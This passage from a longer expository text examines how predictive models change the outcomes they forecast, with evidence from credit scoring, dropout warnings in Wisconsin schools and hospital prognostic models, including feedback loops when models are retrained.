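These methods work only if the lender has kept the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues stress that data sets about people seldom include the predictions in use when the outcomes arose. Recomputing them later is risky because the lender may have updated the model, corrected the features or let staff override the score. The log should record the score the system used, the features at that moment, the time, and the resulting decision.

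If the lender randomises scores, it also needs to record the probability of each possible score and which score was drawn. If it does this by adding noise, it needs to store both the original prediction and the random number. The recorded probabilities must be the ones in force when it made the decision, since a lender may randomise more for some borrowers than for others or change its policy halfway through the year. For regression discontinuity, it needs every cut-off and the dates each applied, along with working copies of old models.

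The log should also include the history of retraining. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show that an error in one model changes the data from which the next model learns, so uncertainty carries over from one round to the next. They make small changes to the deployed policy to estimate how strongly the data respond to a model. In their simulations, confidence regions that ignored uncertainty from earlier rounds could miss the true value far more often than their stated error rate.

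Outcomes may take years to arrive, so the lender has to start the log long before the data become useful. Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no public data set made for studying whether predictions change outcomes. For their case study, they used records from an online fashion shop, which included randomly chosen positions for the items it recommended.

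## Credit scores and loan default

Lenders rarely randomise credit scores, but scoring formulas sometimes assign different scores to otherwise similar people. Economists have used these differences to test whether a lower score makes a person more likely to default. Their estimates range from no detectable effect to a very large one, depending on the borrowers and what changed for them.

### From the score to the repayment

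An American credit score is a number calculated from a person's credit report, the record that a credit bureau keeps of their loans, payments and credit applications. A high credit score means a low predicted risk, unlike the lender's scores in the earlier examples. The risk is usually that of defaulting within 24 months, where defaulting means paying less than the minimum due three months in a row.

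A lender can use a borrower's credit score to decide whether to approve a loan, what interest rate to charge and how much to lend. VantageScore's *Thinking About Applying for a Loan?* (2023), a consumer guide from a company that produces credit scores, describes banks that target different score ranges and price their loans accordingly. Credit limits can also change abruptly at certain scores. *Credit and Voting* (2024) searched for jumps in people's total credit limits at five-point steps between 560 and 660, a range that contained 21.3 percent of the people in its data. Losing five points may substantially reduce the credit available to someone just above such a threshold but have no effect for someone midway between two thresholds.

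Getting credit can make default more or less likely. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses a simple model of this, in which a bank lends to everyone whose score x is at least θ. The probability of default is g₀(x) for people without the loan and g₀(x) + λ for people with it. λ is negative if the loan helps borrowers get through a bad month and positive if it adds to debts they already struggle to pay. When the bank moves its threshold, outcomes change only for applicants whose scores lie between the old threshold and the new one.

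Chava and Paradkar found that loans from online marketplaces affected borrowers' credit scores, which prompted banks to lend those borrowers more. Credit-card defaults then rose sharply, especially among subprime borrowers, who have low scores. A score that understates someone's risk can therefore also contribute to a default.

Borrowers may also react to their scores. In a field experiment with more than 400,000 people repaying student loans, *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* found that telling borrowers they could look up their FICO score, a widely used American credit score, reduced late payments. In a survey, these borrowers were less likely to overestimate their scores, which may explain the effect. The experiment varied whether people were told about their scores, not the scores themselves, so it doesn't show what effect a lower score would have had.

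### Selective labels

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan. This is the problem of selective labels, and people easily confuse it with influence. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the lender accepts the 600 with the best scores, of whom 5 percent default. If it had accepted the other 400 on the same terms, 15 percent of them would have defaulted. The default rate among all 1,000 would have been 9 percent, but the lender's records show 5 percent. This gap can appear even if the scores didn't change anyone's ability to repay on those terms, because they determined whose repayments the lender could observe.

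The lender could fill in the missing outcomes by approving some low-scoring applicants at random on ordinary terms and seeing how they repay. Measuring the score's influence requires a different experiment, in which the lender gives different scores to similar people and follows all of them.

*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) showed that widely used credit scores are noisier indicators of default risk for groups that American lenders have historically served badly. Banks don't see whether applicants they reject would have repaid, so the paper estimates the risk of applicants on the edge of approval using an instrument that changes how many loans a bank makes. If the instrument leads a bank to make 10 additional loans, and 3 additional defaults follow, the default rate among these marginal borrowers is 30 percent. This recovers some of the missing outcomes, but it doesn't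 show whether those borrowers would have repaid more reliably with a higher score or a lower interest rate.

How much selective labels matter depends on what the credit score predicts. If it predicts default on the loan a person applied for, a rejected applicant has no outcome. If it predicts default on any account in the credit report, a rejected applicant with other debts has an outcome, and the rejection may have changed it.

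### The 14-day rule

When someone applies for a loan, the lender requests their credit report, and the bureau records the request on it as an inquiry. According to VantageScore, an inquiry lowers a score by five to ten points, which a person can regain in as little as three months. A borrower who compares offers from three mortgage lenders will have three inquiries but wants only one loan, so VantageScore counts several inquiries from mortgage or car lenders within 14 days as a single search. Older versions of the FICO score also allow 14 days for rate shopping and newer ones allow 45, according to myFICO, the company's consumer site, so two versions can produce different scores from the same report on the same day.

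Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, used this rule to test whether scores cause defaults. If two people each apply to two lenders, one 13 days apart and the other 15 days apart, both credit reports list two inquiries, but the formula counts one for the first person and two for the second. The second person gets a lower score, even though a loan officer reading both reports would see almost no difference between them.

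Duarte and Fonseca used a regression discontinuity to compare consumers on either side of the cut-off. An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It did not affect default among consumers with clean records, but it raised default by 3.2 percentage points over two years among those with prior derogatories, which are marks on the report for past trouble such as a serious late payment.

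They also estimate that, for consumers with prior derogatory marks on their credit records, at least 13 percent of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. People with lower scores default more often partly because they were already in worse financial difficulty and partly because the low score itself made default more likely. If one group of these consumers had a default rate 20 percentage points higher than a group with higher scores, and the 13 percent applied evenly, the scores would have caused at least 2.6 of those points.

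The comparison assumes that people just inside and just outside the 14 days would otherwise have defaulted at the same rate. Scoring companies advertise the rule to borrowers, so careful planners may fit their applications within the 14 days. These people probably default less anyway, which would make the extra counted inquiry look more harmful than it is. An analyst can check for this by looking for an unusual number of people just inside the cut-off, or for better payment histories among them. Weekdays could also distort the comparison, because someone who shops for cars on two Saturdays can produce a gap of 14 days but never one of 15. If that matters, default should also change abruptly around gaps of 7 and 21 days, where this rule changes nothing.

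Another assumption is that the second inquiry does its harm through the score. A lender with its own model might count inquiries by the same 14-day rule and react to the second inquiry without looking at the score. Most of the harm would still come from an automated judgement of risk, but the score's developer would be wrong to attribute all of it to the score.

This method works only if the rule changes credit scores. In 2023 the American credit bureaus deleted medical debts under $500 from credit reports, which made the $500 cutoff a possible experiment of the same kind. Lown Institute's *The paradox of medical debt relief* reports that researchers found an average score change of only 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and no significant change in credit limits or repayment. Because scores changed so little, the study could show little about whether they influence repayment.

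An increase of 3.2 percentage points in default is surprisingly large for a five-point drop in score. It amounts to 0.64 percentage points for each point of score. *Life after (Soft) Default* (2023) found that people's scores fall by about 100 points after a payment is 90 days late. At the same rate, that fall would raise their chance of default by about 64 percentage points, which is hard to believe. The effect of a five-point drop probably depends on whether it takes someone across a lender's threshold. Suppose thresholds are 25 points apart and scores are evenly spread between them. A five-point drop then takes one person in five across a threshold. If only those people are affected, an average increase of 3.2 percentage points means that their chance of default rises by 16 percentage points.

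### Accuracy and separation

A scoring company may or may not want to prevent the defaults its scores cause, depending on how it measures success. Duarte and Fonseca show that a company would want to limit these self-fulfilling defaults if it aims for accurate forecasts, but not if it aims to separate defaulters from non-defaulters. In the second case, the defaults that a low score causes make the score look better at telling the two groups apart.

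A small example shows how the two aims conflict. A lender has 1,000 borrowers with clean records, who default with probability 0.05 whatever their forecast, and 1,000 with negative marks on their credit records. The second group defaults with probability 0.20 on ordinary terms and 0.30 on more expensive terms, which the lender imposes whenever the forecast is above 0.25. The scorer can forecast either 0.20 or 0.30 for this group and be correct, because the forecast determines the terms.

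| | Forecast of 0.20 for the second group | Forecast of 0.30 for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in total | 250 | 350 |
| Average squared error | 0.104 | 0.129 |
| Defaulters with the worse score | 80% | 86% |
| Non-defaulters with the worse score | 46% | 42% |

The lower forecast has the smaller error, because an event with probability 0.20 is easier to predict than one with probability 0.30, but the higher forecast better separates defaulters from non-defaulters. With the lower forecast, the share of people with the worse score is 34 percentage points higher among defaulters than among non-defaulters. With the higher forecast, the difference is 43 points, because of 100 defaults that would not have happened on ordinary terms. Credit scores rank people rather than state probabilities, so separation is a natural way to judge them, but a company that judges its scores this way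 has no reason to look for the defaults they cause.

Accuracy is a better guide here only because default is less likely than not. If the second group's probability of default were 0.70 on ordinary terms and 0.80 on expensive ones, causing the extra defaults would reduce its squared error from 0.21 to 0.16. (Later sections take up scoring rules as incentives for forecasters.)

### A trial of interest rates in Mexico

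The 14-day rule shows the effect of a lower score but not how much of it comes from interest rates. A randomised trial in Mexico isolated the effect of the interest rate. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trial, in which a large bank randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders to eight groups, each with a different combination of annual interest rate (15, 25, 35 or 45 percent) and minimum monthly payment (5 or 10 percent of the amount due). The trial ran from March 2007 to May 2009. The card was aimed at people with little or no credit history and accounted for about 15 percent of first-time formal loans in the country.

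About 19 percent of the cardholders defaulted during the experiment. Cutting the interest rate from 45 to 15 percent reduced default by 2.5 percentage points. Regulators at the central bank had predicted an average fall of 8.6 points, and experts on a forecasting platform for social scientists had predicted 5. Among the newest borrowers, who had held the card for less than a year when the trial began, the interest rate had no effect on default. They were also the riskiest customers, and 36 percent of them defaulted, compared with 18 percent of customers who had been with the bank for at least two years.

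Doubling the minimum payment raised the default rate by 0.8 percentage points during the experiment and lowered it by 1 percentage point afterwards, once the bank had returned everyone to the same terms. Larger payments strain a household's budget at first but leave it with less debt later. A developer who stopped measuring after 26 months would have missed the later fall in defaults and might have got the direction of the total effect wrong.

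Losing a job raised default far more than either change in terms. Castellanos and colleagues matched the cardholders to social security records and used mass layoffs to identify people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Job loss raised default by 7.6 percentage points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point change in the interest rate over the same period. The difference seems to come from the amount of money involved. Losing 1,000 pesos over 18 months was associated with a rise in default of 0.36 to 0.51 percentage points, whether the cause was a lost job, a higher rate or a larger minimum payment.

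Random assignment makes this the most reliable of the credit studies, and the bank could observe every outcome because everyone in the trial already had a card. But the bank varied only the card's terms, not the credit score. To predict how a lower score would affect default, a lender would also need to know how much its staff or software raises the rate in response. The trial also can't show what happens to applicants a bank turns away.

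### A downgrade caused by the exchange rate

In *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, Garmaise and Natividad (2017) studied people in Peru whose credit ratings fell because of the currency market. Peruvian banks rate each client from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss) according to how late the client's payments are. The worse the rating, the more the bank must set aside to cover a possible loss, from 1 percent to 100 percent of the loan. If a bank that holds at least 20 percent of a person's debt gives a bad rating, the person's other banks must adopt it.

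Many Peruvians had debts in both soles and US dollars. Suppose someone owes 19 percent of their debt on a badly rated dollar loan from one bank and 81 percent on a well-rated soles loan from another. If the dollar rises by 6.6 percent, the bad loan reaches 20 percent of the total, and the second bank has to downgrade the borrower. If the bad loan is in soles and the good one in dollars, the same rise shrinks the bad loan's share to about 18 percent, and the second bank doesn't have to downgrade the borrower.

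Garmaise and Natividad compared borrowers just above and just below the 20 percent line between 2001 and 2011. The effect on ratings was statistically significant for no more than five months, although the estimates shrank little over the first year. The downgraded borrowers received less new credit over the next three years and were less likely to start dealing with a new bank. Their banks could have worked out that the downgrade carried no information about them, but a bank that must set aside more money against a loan has a reason to avoid the borrower even if it doesn't believe the rating.

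Many downgraded borrowers tried to repair their finances. They were more likely to pay down their most delinquent loans, and more of them cleared their credit-card balances in the first year. Two or three years later, they were also more likely to have left the consumer loan market entirely. Garmaise and Natividad examined people whom every lender had placed in the lowest class. They estimated that the bad rating itself accounted for 25 to 65 percent of the later fall in these people's borrowing, depending on how many years had passed.

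These results show how a rating affects a person's access to credit, but they don't show that a bad rating leads to more default, since people can borrow less without defaulting more. Some borrowers apparently responded to the downgrade by repaying, which would make a bad rating partly self-defeating. People who leave the market also have no new loans to default on, so a lender that looked only at later loans could mistake their absence for an improvement in repayment.

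The design is valid only if exchange rates affect borrowers near the line solely through the rule. A stronger dollar also makes dollar debts harder to repay, but this effect is gradual and does not jump when a loan reaches 20 percent. Borrowers could still cross the line on purpose by paying off one loan faster than another, so Garmaise and Natividad took each person's balances from the previous month and applied only the change in the exchange rate. They also found no significant change in rating among borrowers whose loans all had similar ratings, for whom crossing 20 percent should not matter. The main weakness is that the sample covers only people with several banks, debts in two currencies and one loan rated much worse than the rest.

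### A 76 percent fall in an online marketplace

The largest estimate comes from an online lending marketplace in the United States. Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth used a regulatory change in March 2020 that altered the credit ratings of borrowers with similar risk. According to the abstract of their paper, which appears in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*, a FICO score one standard deviation higher reduces the default rate over the following year by 76 percent. A default rate of 10 percent, for example, would fall to 2.4 percent.

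A study of this kind works only if the regulatory change moved scores without affecting borrowers' ability to pay. That is hard to establish for March 2020, because several pandemic measures affected both. *Debt Moratoria* found that one of them, the pause on federal student loan payments, sharply reduced delinquencies on student loans and raised credit scores. The pause also left borrowers in repayment with an extra $280 a month on average, according to *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers’ Credit Access*. Someone who gained both 30 points and $280 a month might default less often because of the money alone. To rule this out, an analyst would have to compare borrowers who received the same relief but whose scores changed by different amounts, and check that the groups had repaid at similar rates before March 2020.

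### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What changed | Borrowers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duarte and Fonseca | Score, by 5 points | US consumers near a 14-day cut-off | Default up 3.2 points over two years with prior derogatories; no response with clean records |
| Castellanos and colleagues | Interest rate, by 30 points | Mexican cardholders, many new to credit | Default down 2.5 points over 26 months; no effect on the newest |
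| Garmaise and Natividad | Rating, by a banking rule | Peruvians with one bad loan and debts in two currencies | Less credit for three years |
| Purnanandam and Wirth | FICO score, by one standard deviation | US online borrowers in 2020 | Default rate down 76 percent over one year |

In Mexico, each percentage point of interest changed the default rate by about 0.08 percentage points. If American consumers with derogatory marks on their credit reports reacted in the same way, and only to interest rates, raising their default rate by 3.2 points would require an interest rate increase of about 38 percentage points, which no lender would add for a five-point difference in credit score. So either these consumers are far more sensitive to interest than Mexican cardholders, or most of the harm comes from refused applications and lower credit limits. The second explanation fits the Peruvian evidence,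 in which a downgrade reduced people's access to credit for three years, but none of these studies followed the same people through every step.

The two American estimates are easier to reconcile. Suppose that one standard deviation is 50 points and that each point changes the default rate by the same proportion. A 76 percent fall over 50 points then implies that losing five points raises the default rate by about 15 percent. That is an increase of 3.1 percentage points for people who would otherwise default at a rate of 20 percent, almost the same as Duarte and Fonseca's figure, but only 0.3 percentage points for people who would otherwise default at a rate of 2 percent. These assumptions are guesses, and one study covers a single year while the other covers two, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the calculation shows that two similar effects can look very different when one is given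 as a proportion and the other in percentage points.

### Influence on some borrowers and not on others

By the same arithmetic, Duarte and Fonseca's result for clean records could have two explanations. Scores may have no influence on these consumers, perhaps because several lenders would still accept them after a five-point drop. Or scores may affect everyone in the same proportion, with an effect on safe borrowers too small to see. In a simple randomised trial, a lender would need fewer than 3,000 people in each arm to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 23.1 percent, but more than 30,000 to detect a rise from 2 to 2.3 percent. Researchers who find no response should therefore report the largest effect their data could have missed.

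The Mexican trial is evidence that influence doesn't simply grow with risk. The newest cardholders defaulted twice as often as the long-standing ones, yet they were the group for whom the interest rate made no difference. They were also more likely to lose their jobs, and a lower rate does little for someone who has lost their income. In the United States, by contrast, the effect appeared among people with bad records. A developer therefore can't identify the borrowers a model influences by picking those with the worst forecasts.

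The developer has to estimate the influence separately for each group and choose the groups before seeing the results. Otherwise, even if the score influences none of 20 groups, one will usually appear to be influenced at the 5 percent significance level. The developer must also define the groups using facts from before the score changed. If the developer sorted people by their records two years later, those whom a low score had pushed into default would count as people with derogatory marks, and the clean group would look unaffected because everyone affected had left it.

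Finding a statistically significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the effect differs between them. If the estimates were 3.2 and 1.5 percentage points, each with a standard error of 1, only the first would be significant, but the gap of 1.7 would have a standard error of 1.4 and could easily be due to chance. An overall average can also hide a real difference between groups. If one consumer in five had prior derogatories, and five points of credit score raised default by 3.2 percentage points for them and had no effect on everyone else, the average effect would be 0.64 percentage points. A lender might dismiss that as negligible, although the score would be causing defaults among a fifth of its customers.

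## Risk warnings in schools and hospitals

Schools and hospitals issue risk warnings so that staff can prevent the predicted outcome, such as dropout or septic shock. Lenders, by contrast, use credit scores to protect themselves against default, and any effect on the borrower is a by-product. When a school or hospital warning works as intended, the prediction is less likely to come true. Developers need to know whether the warnings have this effect, but they can draw the wrong conclusion from the usual measures of accuracy.

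### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department runs the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which forecasts each student's probability of graduating from high school on time. School staff see the forecast and a label of low, moderate or high risk. About 11 percent of students get the high-risk label and 6 percent the moderate one. The department advises schools to help high-risk students immediately, for example with tutoring or counselling.

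*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 students who had received forecasts in eighth grade. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group. The labels sorted students well, but the forecasts were too pessimistic. For example, white students given about a 35 percent chance of graduating on time did so about 80 percent of the time. Warnings that helped students graduate would also make the forecasts look too pessimistic, but hardly by 45 percentage points.

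Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity to measure the effect of the labels. DEWS adds a margin of error, nearly always about 0.03, to each forecast and labels the student high risk if the total is below 0.785. They compared the 1,888 students whose totals were within 0.01 of this cutoff, in districts that consulted the system at least once a year. Students on either side had similar attendance and backgrounds. They estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and that a moderate label instead of a low one raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

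Both intervals include zero, so these results don't establish whether the labels helped anyone. A gain of five points would be substantial, about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. The data count against a gain of much more than 12 points from the high-risk label, or a loss of much more than 2. A 75 percent interval, from 0.8 to 8.7 points, excludes zero, but about one in four intervals calculated this way misses the true value.

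The estimate also depends on how many students the comparison includes. It was 5.7 points when the researchers halved the maximum distance from the cut-off and 2.4 points when they doubled it. Every interval included zero. The researchers regard the results as consistent, but there is little reason to trust the figure of five points in particular. They would have needed about four times as many students near the cut-off to have a good chance of distinguishing a true five-point gain from zero.

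Descriptions of this result vary. The abstract of the first version, from April 2023, reported no evidence that DEWS had improved graduation rates. In the abstract of the 2025 published version, Perdomo and colleagues write that it may have caused a single-digit percentage increase, but that they can't reliably rule out that it had no benefit. *Social Prediction*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that the system showed no effect, a stronger conclusion than the interval supports.

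The comparison could also miss some of the system's influence. Schools typically rank students by their forecasts and start with those at greatest risk. Students just above and below the cut-off are next to each other in that ranking, so a counsellor who works from the list may treat them alike. The forecasts could then affect graduation without producing a jump at the cut-off. State totals would not be enough to detect this effect, because a five-point gain for 11 percent of students raises the overall graduation rate by only about half a point.

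Perdomo and colleagues therefore tried another test, based on work by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, training one model on the students' features alone and another on those features plus the DEWS forecasts and labels. If the forecasts had influenced graduation, the second model might have been more accurate, but both had an average squared error of 0.052. The test requires overlap, meaning that students with the same features sometimes receive different forecasts. Because DEWS is deterministic, the only overlap came from retraining the models each year. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been too little for the test to work.

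### Why accurate warnings may not help

In a typical year, about a third of Wisconsin's districts did not log on to the system, so its forecasts could not help their students. Many of these districts were small and rural, where teachers know their students personally and may learn nothing new from a warning. Staff who do learn something new still need an effective way to help. Perdomo and colleagues think that finding one is the main difficulty and that identifying the students is comparatively easy.

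They support this with a comparison of two new models. One used everything known about each student, including test scores and attendance, while the other used only facts about the student's school and district. Among the 11 percent of students each model placed at greatest risk, 61 percent of the full model's group graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of the simpler model's group. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of all students who left without a diploma. If students drop out because of conditions shared across a whole school, tutoring one student leaves most of those conditions in place, however accurately a model chose that student. But a list of schools would leave out struggling students in successful districts, whom an individual forecast can find.

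### A trial in 73 schools

Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, report a federally funded trial of a different warning system. They randomly assigned 37 high schools in three Midwestern states to use it during the 2014/15 school year and 36 to continue as before. The trial included 37,671 students in their first or second year of high school.

| Share of students after one year | With the system | Without it |
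|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10 percent of teaching time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed a course | 21% | 26% |
| Had a low grade average | 17% | 19% |
| Were suspended | 9% | 9% |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and course failure were statistically significant. The system flags students based on attendance, grades, credits and suspensions, so it changed some of its own inputs. It is unknown whether it also changed graduation rates, because the study ended long before these students were due to graduate. Absence may cause students to drop out, or it may be a symptom of problems that do. Faria and colleagues note that the evidence linking these indicators to graduation is only correlational. The system also had no significant effect on credits, which students need to graduate, so the results should not be taken as evidence that graduation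 rates changed.

Randomising whole schools is better than comparing students at a cut-off because it captures both the gains and the losses from a high-risk label. If a counsellor with a fixed number of hours moves time from moderate-risk students to high-risk ones, the moderate-risk students do worse, which makes the label look more helpful than it is in a comparison at the cut-off.

Most schools in this trial did not use the system as its designers intended. REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a summary from the regional laboratory responsible for the study, reports that only two schools implemented the full programme at a moderate or high level, and eight stopped using it during the year. The schools assigned to the system reviewed data no more often and offered no more interventions than the others. It is therefore unclear how the system reduced absence,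 and the trial can't show what full use would achieve.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that, in a trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points over six years. The students received advice as well as forecasts, so the result doesn't show how much the same advisers could have achieved without a model.

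### When saved patients look like false alarms

Hospitals can usually observe the outcome within days, but treatment makes it harder to interpret. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. Suppose the model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40 percent risk, and treatment halves that risk. Only 20 patients then deteriorate, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. The hospital counts the other 80 warnings as false alarms. Sixty of those patients would have been fine without treatment, and treatment prevented the other 20 from deteriorating, but their records don't show which patients are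 which.

A forecast that leads doctors to withhold treatment can help cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model to decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted chance of 9 percent, is refused ECMO and dies. The death appears to confirm the forecast. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out, because none of them receives it.

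Some patients denied ECMO because of a poor forecast would have died even with it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes forecasts that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. In the second case, the forecast did not influence whether the patient died, because a more hopeful one would not have saved them. But doctors can't tell this from the death, because without ECMO the patient would have died whether or not the treatment could have worked.

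### Harmful models can look more accurate

Hospitals often judge a model by its discrimination, called separation in credit scoring. The usual measure is the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, this is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved that doctors' use of a model can harm patients even when the model's AUC stays the same or rises.

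In one example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only patients with better predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

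As an invented example, suppose a centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second survive for six months, and the model forecasts exactly these figures. Without radiotherapy, survival stays at 70 percent in the first group but falls to 30 percent in the second. The centre decides to treat only patients with a forecast above 60 percent.

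| | Everyone treated | Only good forecasts treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The new policy causes 20 deaths within six months, and because of these deaths, the model's predictions separate survivors from non-survivors more accurately. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects.

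A calibration check would reveal a change in this example, because only 30 percent of the patients with a forecast of 50 percent now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes. Either no patient's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference. This is compatible with Perdomo's proof that influential forecasts can be calibrated, because that proof concerns only data from after deployment. A loss of calibration is some evidence of influence, though drift can cause it too. If the cancer centre retrains the model, the evidence disappears. The new forecast of 30 percent is correct for untreated patients with fast-growing tumours, and it keeps them below the threshold for treatment.

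Better discrimination can also be a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that this depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If discrimination improves | If discrimination worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with good forecasts | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with good forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with bad forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
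| No one | Patients with bad forecasts | Harm | Benefit |

A new warning that prompts extra treatment for high-risk patients belongs in the last row, so a fall in discrimination may mean the warning is working. This makes some poor evaluations hard to interpret. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model failed to identify 67 percent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients. If a model flags 50 of 100 patients who are about to develop sepsis, and doctors prevent it in 25 of those 50, then 75 patients still develop sepsis. The model flagged only 25 of these 75, so it appears to have missed 67 percent of cases when it missed half. The miss rate alone can't show whether something similar happened with the Epic model.

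The table applies only when the model uses one feature with two values, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using it only to review models that hospitals have already deployed without proper evaluation. For new models they recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

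Such evidence remains scarce. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* mentions one sepsis system that led to more treatment and another whose introduction was followed by a fall in mortality, but the second finding comes from a before-and-after comparison. Balcarcel and colleagues conclude that few intensive-care models have improved the outcomes that matter to patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, so regulators may not detect the problem either.

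### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

When a model's accuracy falls, the usual response is to retrain it on recent data. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) explain why this can be dangerous in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. Suppose a drug raises the risk of emergency admission. A model's risk scores correctly reflect this, and doctors respond by taking high-risk patients off the drug. The next model's training data list these patients as taking the drug, because the hospital recorded their features before doctors stopped it, but few of them needed emergency care. The new model therefore underestimates the drug's danger.

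Repeated retraining can make forecasts swing back and forth. Suppose a patient's risk of a bad outcome is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it, and doctors treat anyone with a forecast above 30 percent. The first model forecasts 50 percent, so doctors treat these patients and only 10 percent have the bad outcome. A model retrained on these results forecasts 10 percent, so doctors stop treating such patients and the risk returns to 50 percent. If this cycle continues, patients go without the treatment they need under every second model.

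Liley and colleagues proved that this can happen even if doctors respond gradually. Let h(ρ) be the patient's actual risk when doctors see a forecast of ρ. With enough data, retraining replaces ρ with h(ρ). A higher forecast leads to more treatment, so h falls as ρ rises and has exactly one fixed point, where the forecast equals the actual risk. If a small rise in the forecast near that point lowers the actual risk by at least as much, the forecasts end up alternating between two values unless they start at the fixed point.

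A weaker response lets the forecasts converge, but doctors can still misread them. Suppose h(ρ) = 0.6 − 0.4ρ, so the risk without any intervention is 60 percent. Successive models forecast 60, 36, 46 and 42 percent, then settle at about 43 percent. This forecast is correct for patients who receive the treatment that a 43 percent forecast prompts. A doctor who takes it as the risk without treatment will underestimate that risk by 17 percentage points. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting models can make measured performance worse once interventions are in place, so a hospital might reject an improved model.

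In the ECMO case, retraining reinforces the original error. The updated model learns from transplant patients who died without ECMO, and its forecast for the next such patient falls from 9 percent to zero. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) also warn in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that when clinicians change their decisions because of an imperfect model, they change the data later models will learn from.

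One model can also spoil the data for another. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a study that simulated the deployment of predictive models using the records of 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. Performance dropped severely after retraining, even when doctors followed the forecasts fairly rarely. Using a model for one outcome also made the records less reliable for predicting medically related outcomes. A team developing a model to predict death, for example, may need to know whether the hospital already uses one to prevent kidney failure.

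A hospital can avoid training on outcomes that its forecasts have altered by keeping a random hold-out group, for whom it never calculates a forecast. Liley and colleagues point out that comparing this group with everyone else also works like a clinical trial of the model. But patients in the group lose whatever benefit the warnings provide. If warnings save one patient in every hundred, about ten more patients will die in a hold-out group of 1,000 each time the hospital updates the model.

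*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) considers a less burdensome approach for systems that predict whether treatment would be futile, which is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions may have influenced. This leaves less data to learn from and gives extra weight to patients whom doctors treated despite an unfavorable forecast. If doctors chose those patients because they looked unusually strong, the model will be too optimistic about the others.

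### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

Another approach is to change what the model predicts. An ordinary clinical model forecasts what will happen to a patient under whatever care the hospital usually provides. A model for prediction under intervention forecasts what would happen under a treatment that the question specifies:

Pr(Y = 1 | X = x, do(T = t)),

where T is the treatment and t might be "radiotherapy" or "no radiotherapy". In the cancer example, the model would forecast 70 percent survival either way for slow-growing tumours, and 50 percent with radiotherapy or 30 percent without it for fast-growing ones. The centre could then see which patients needed treatment.

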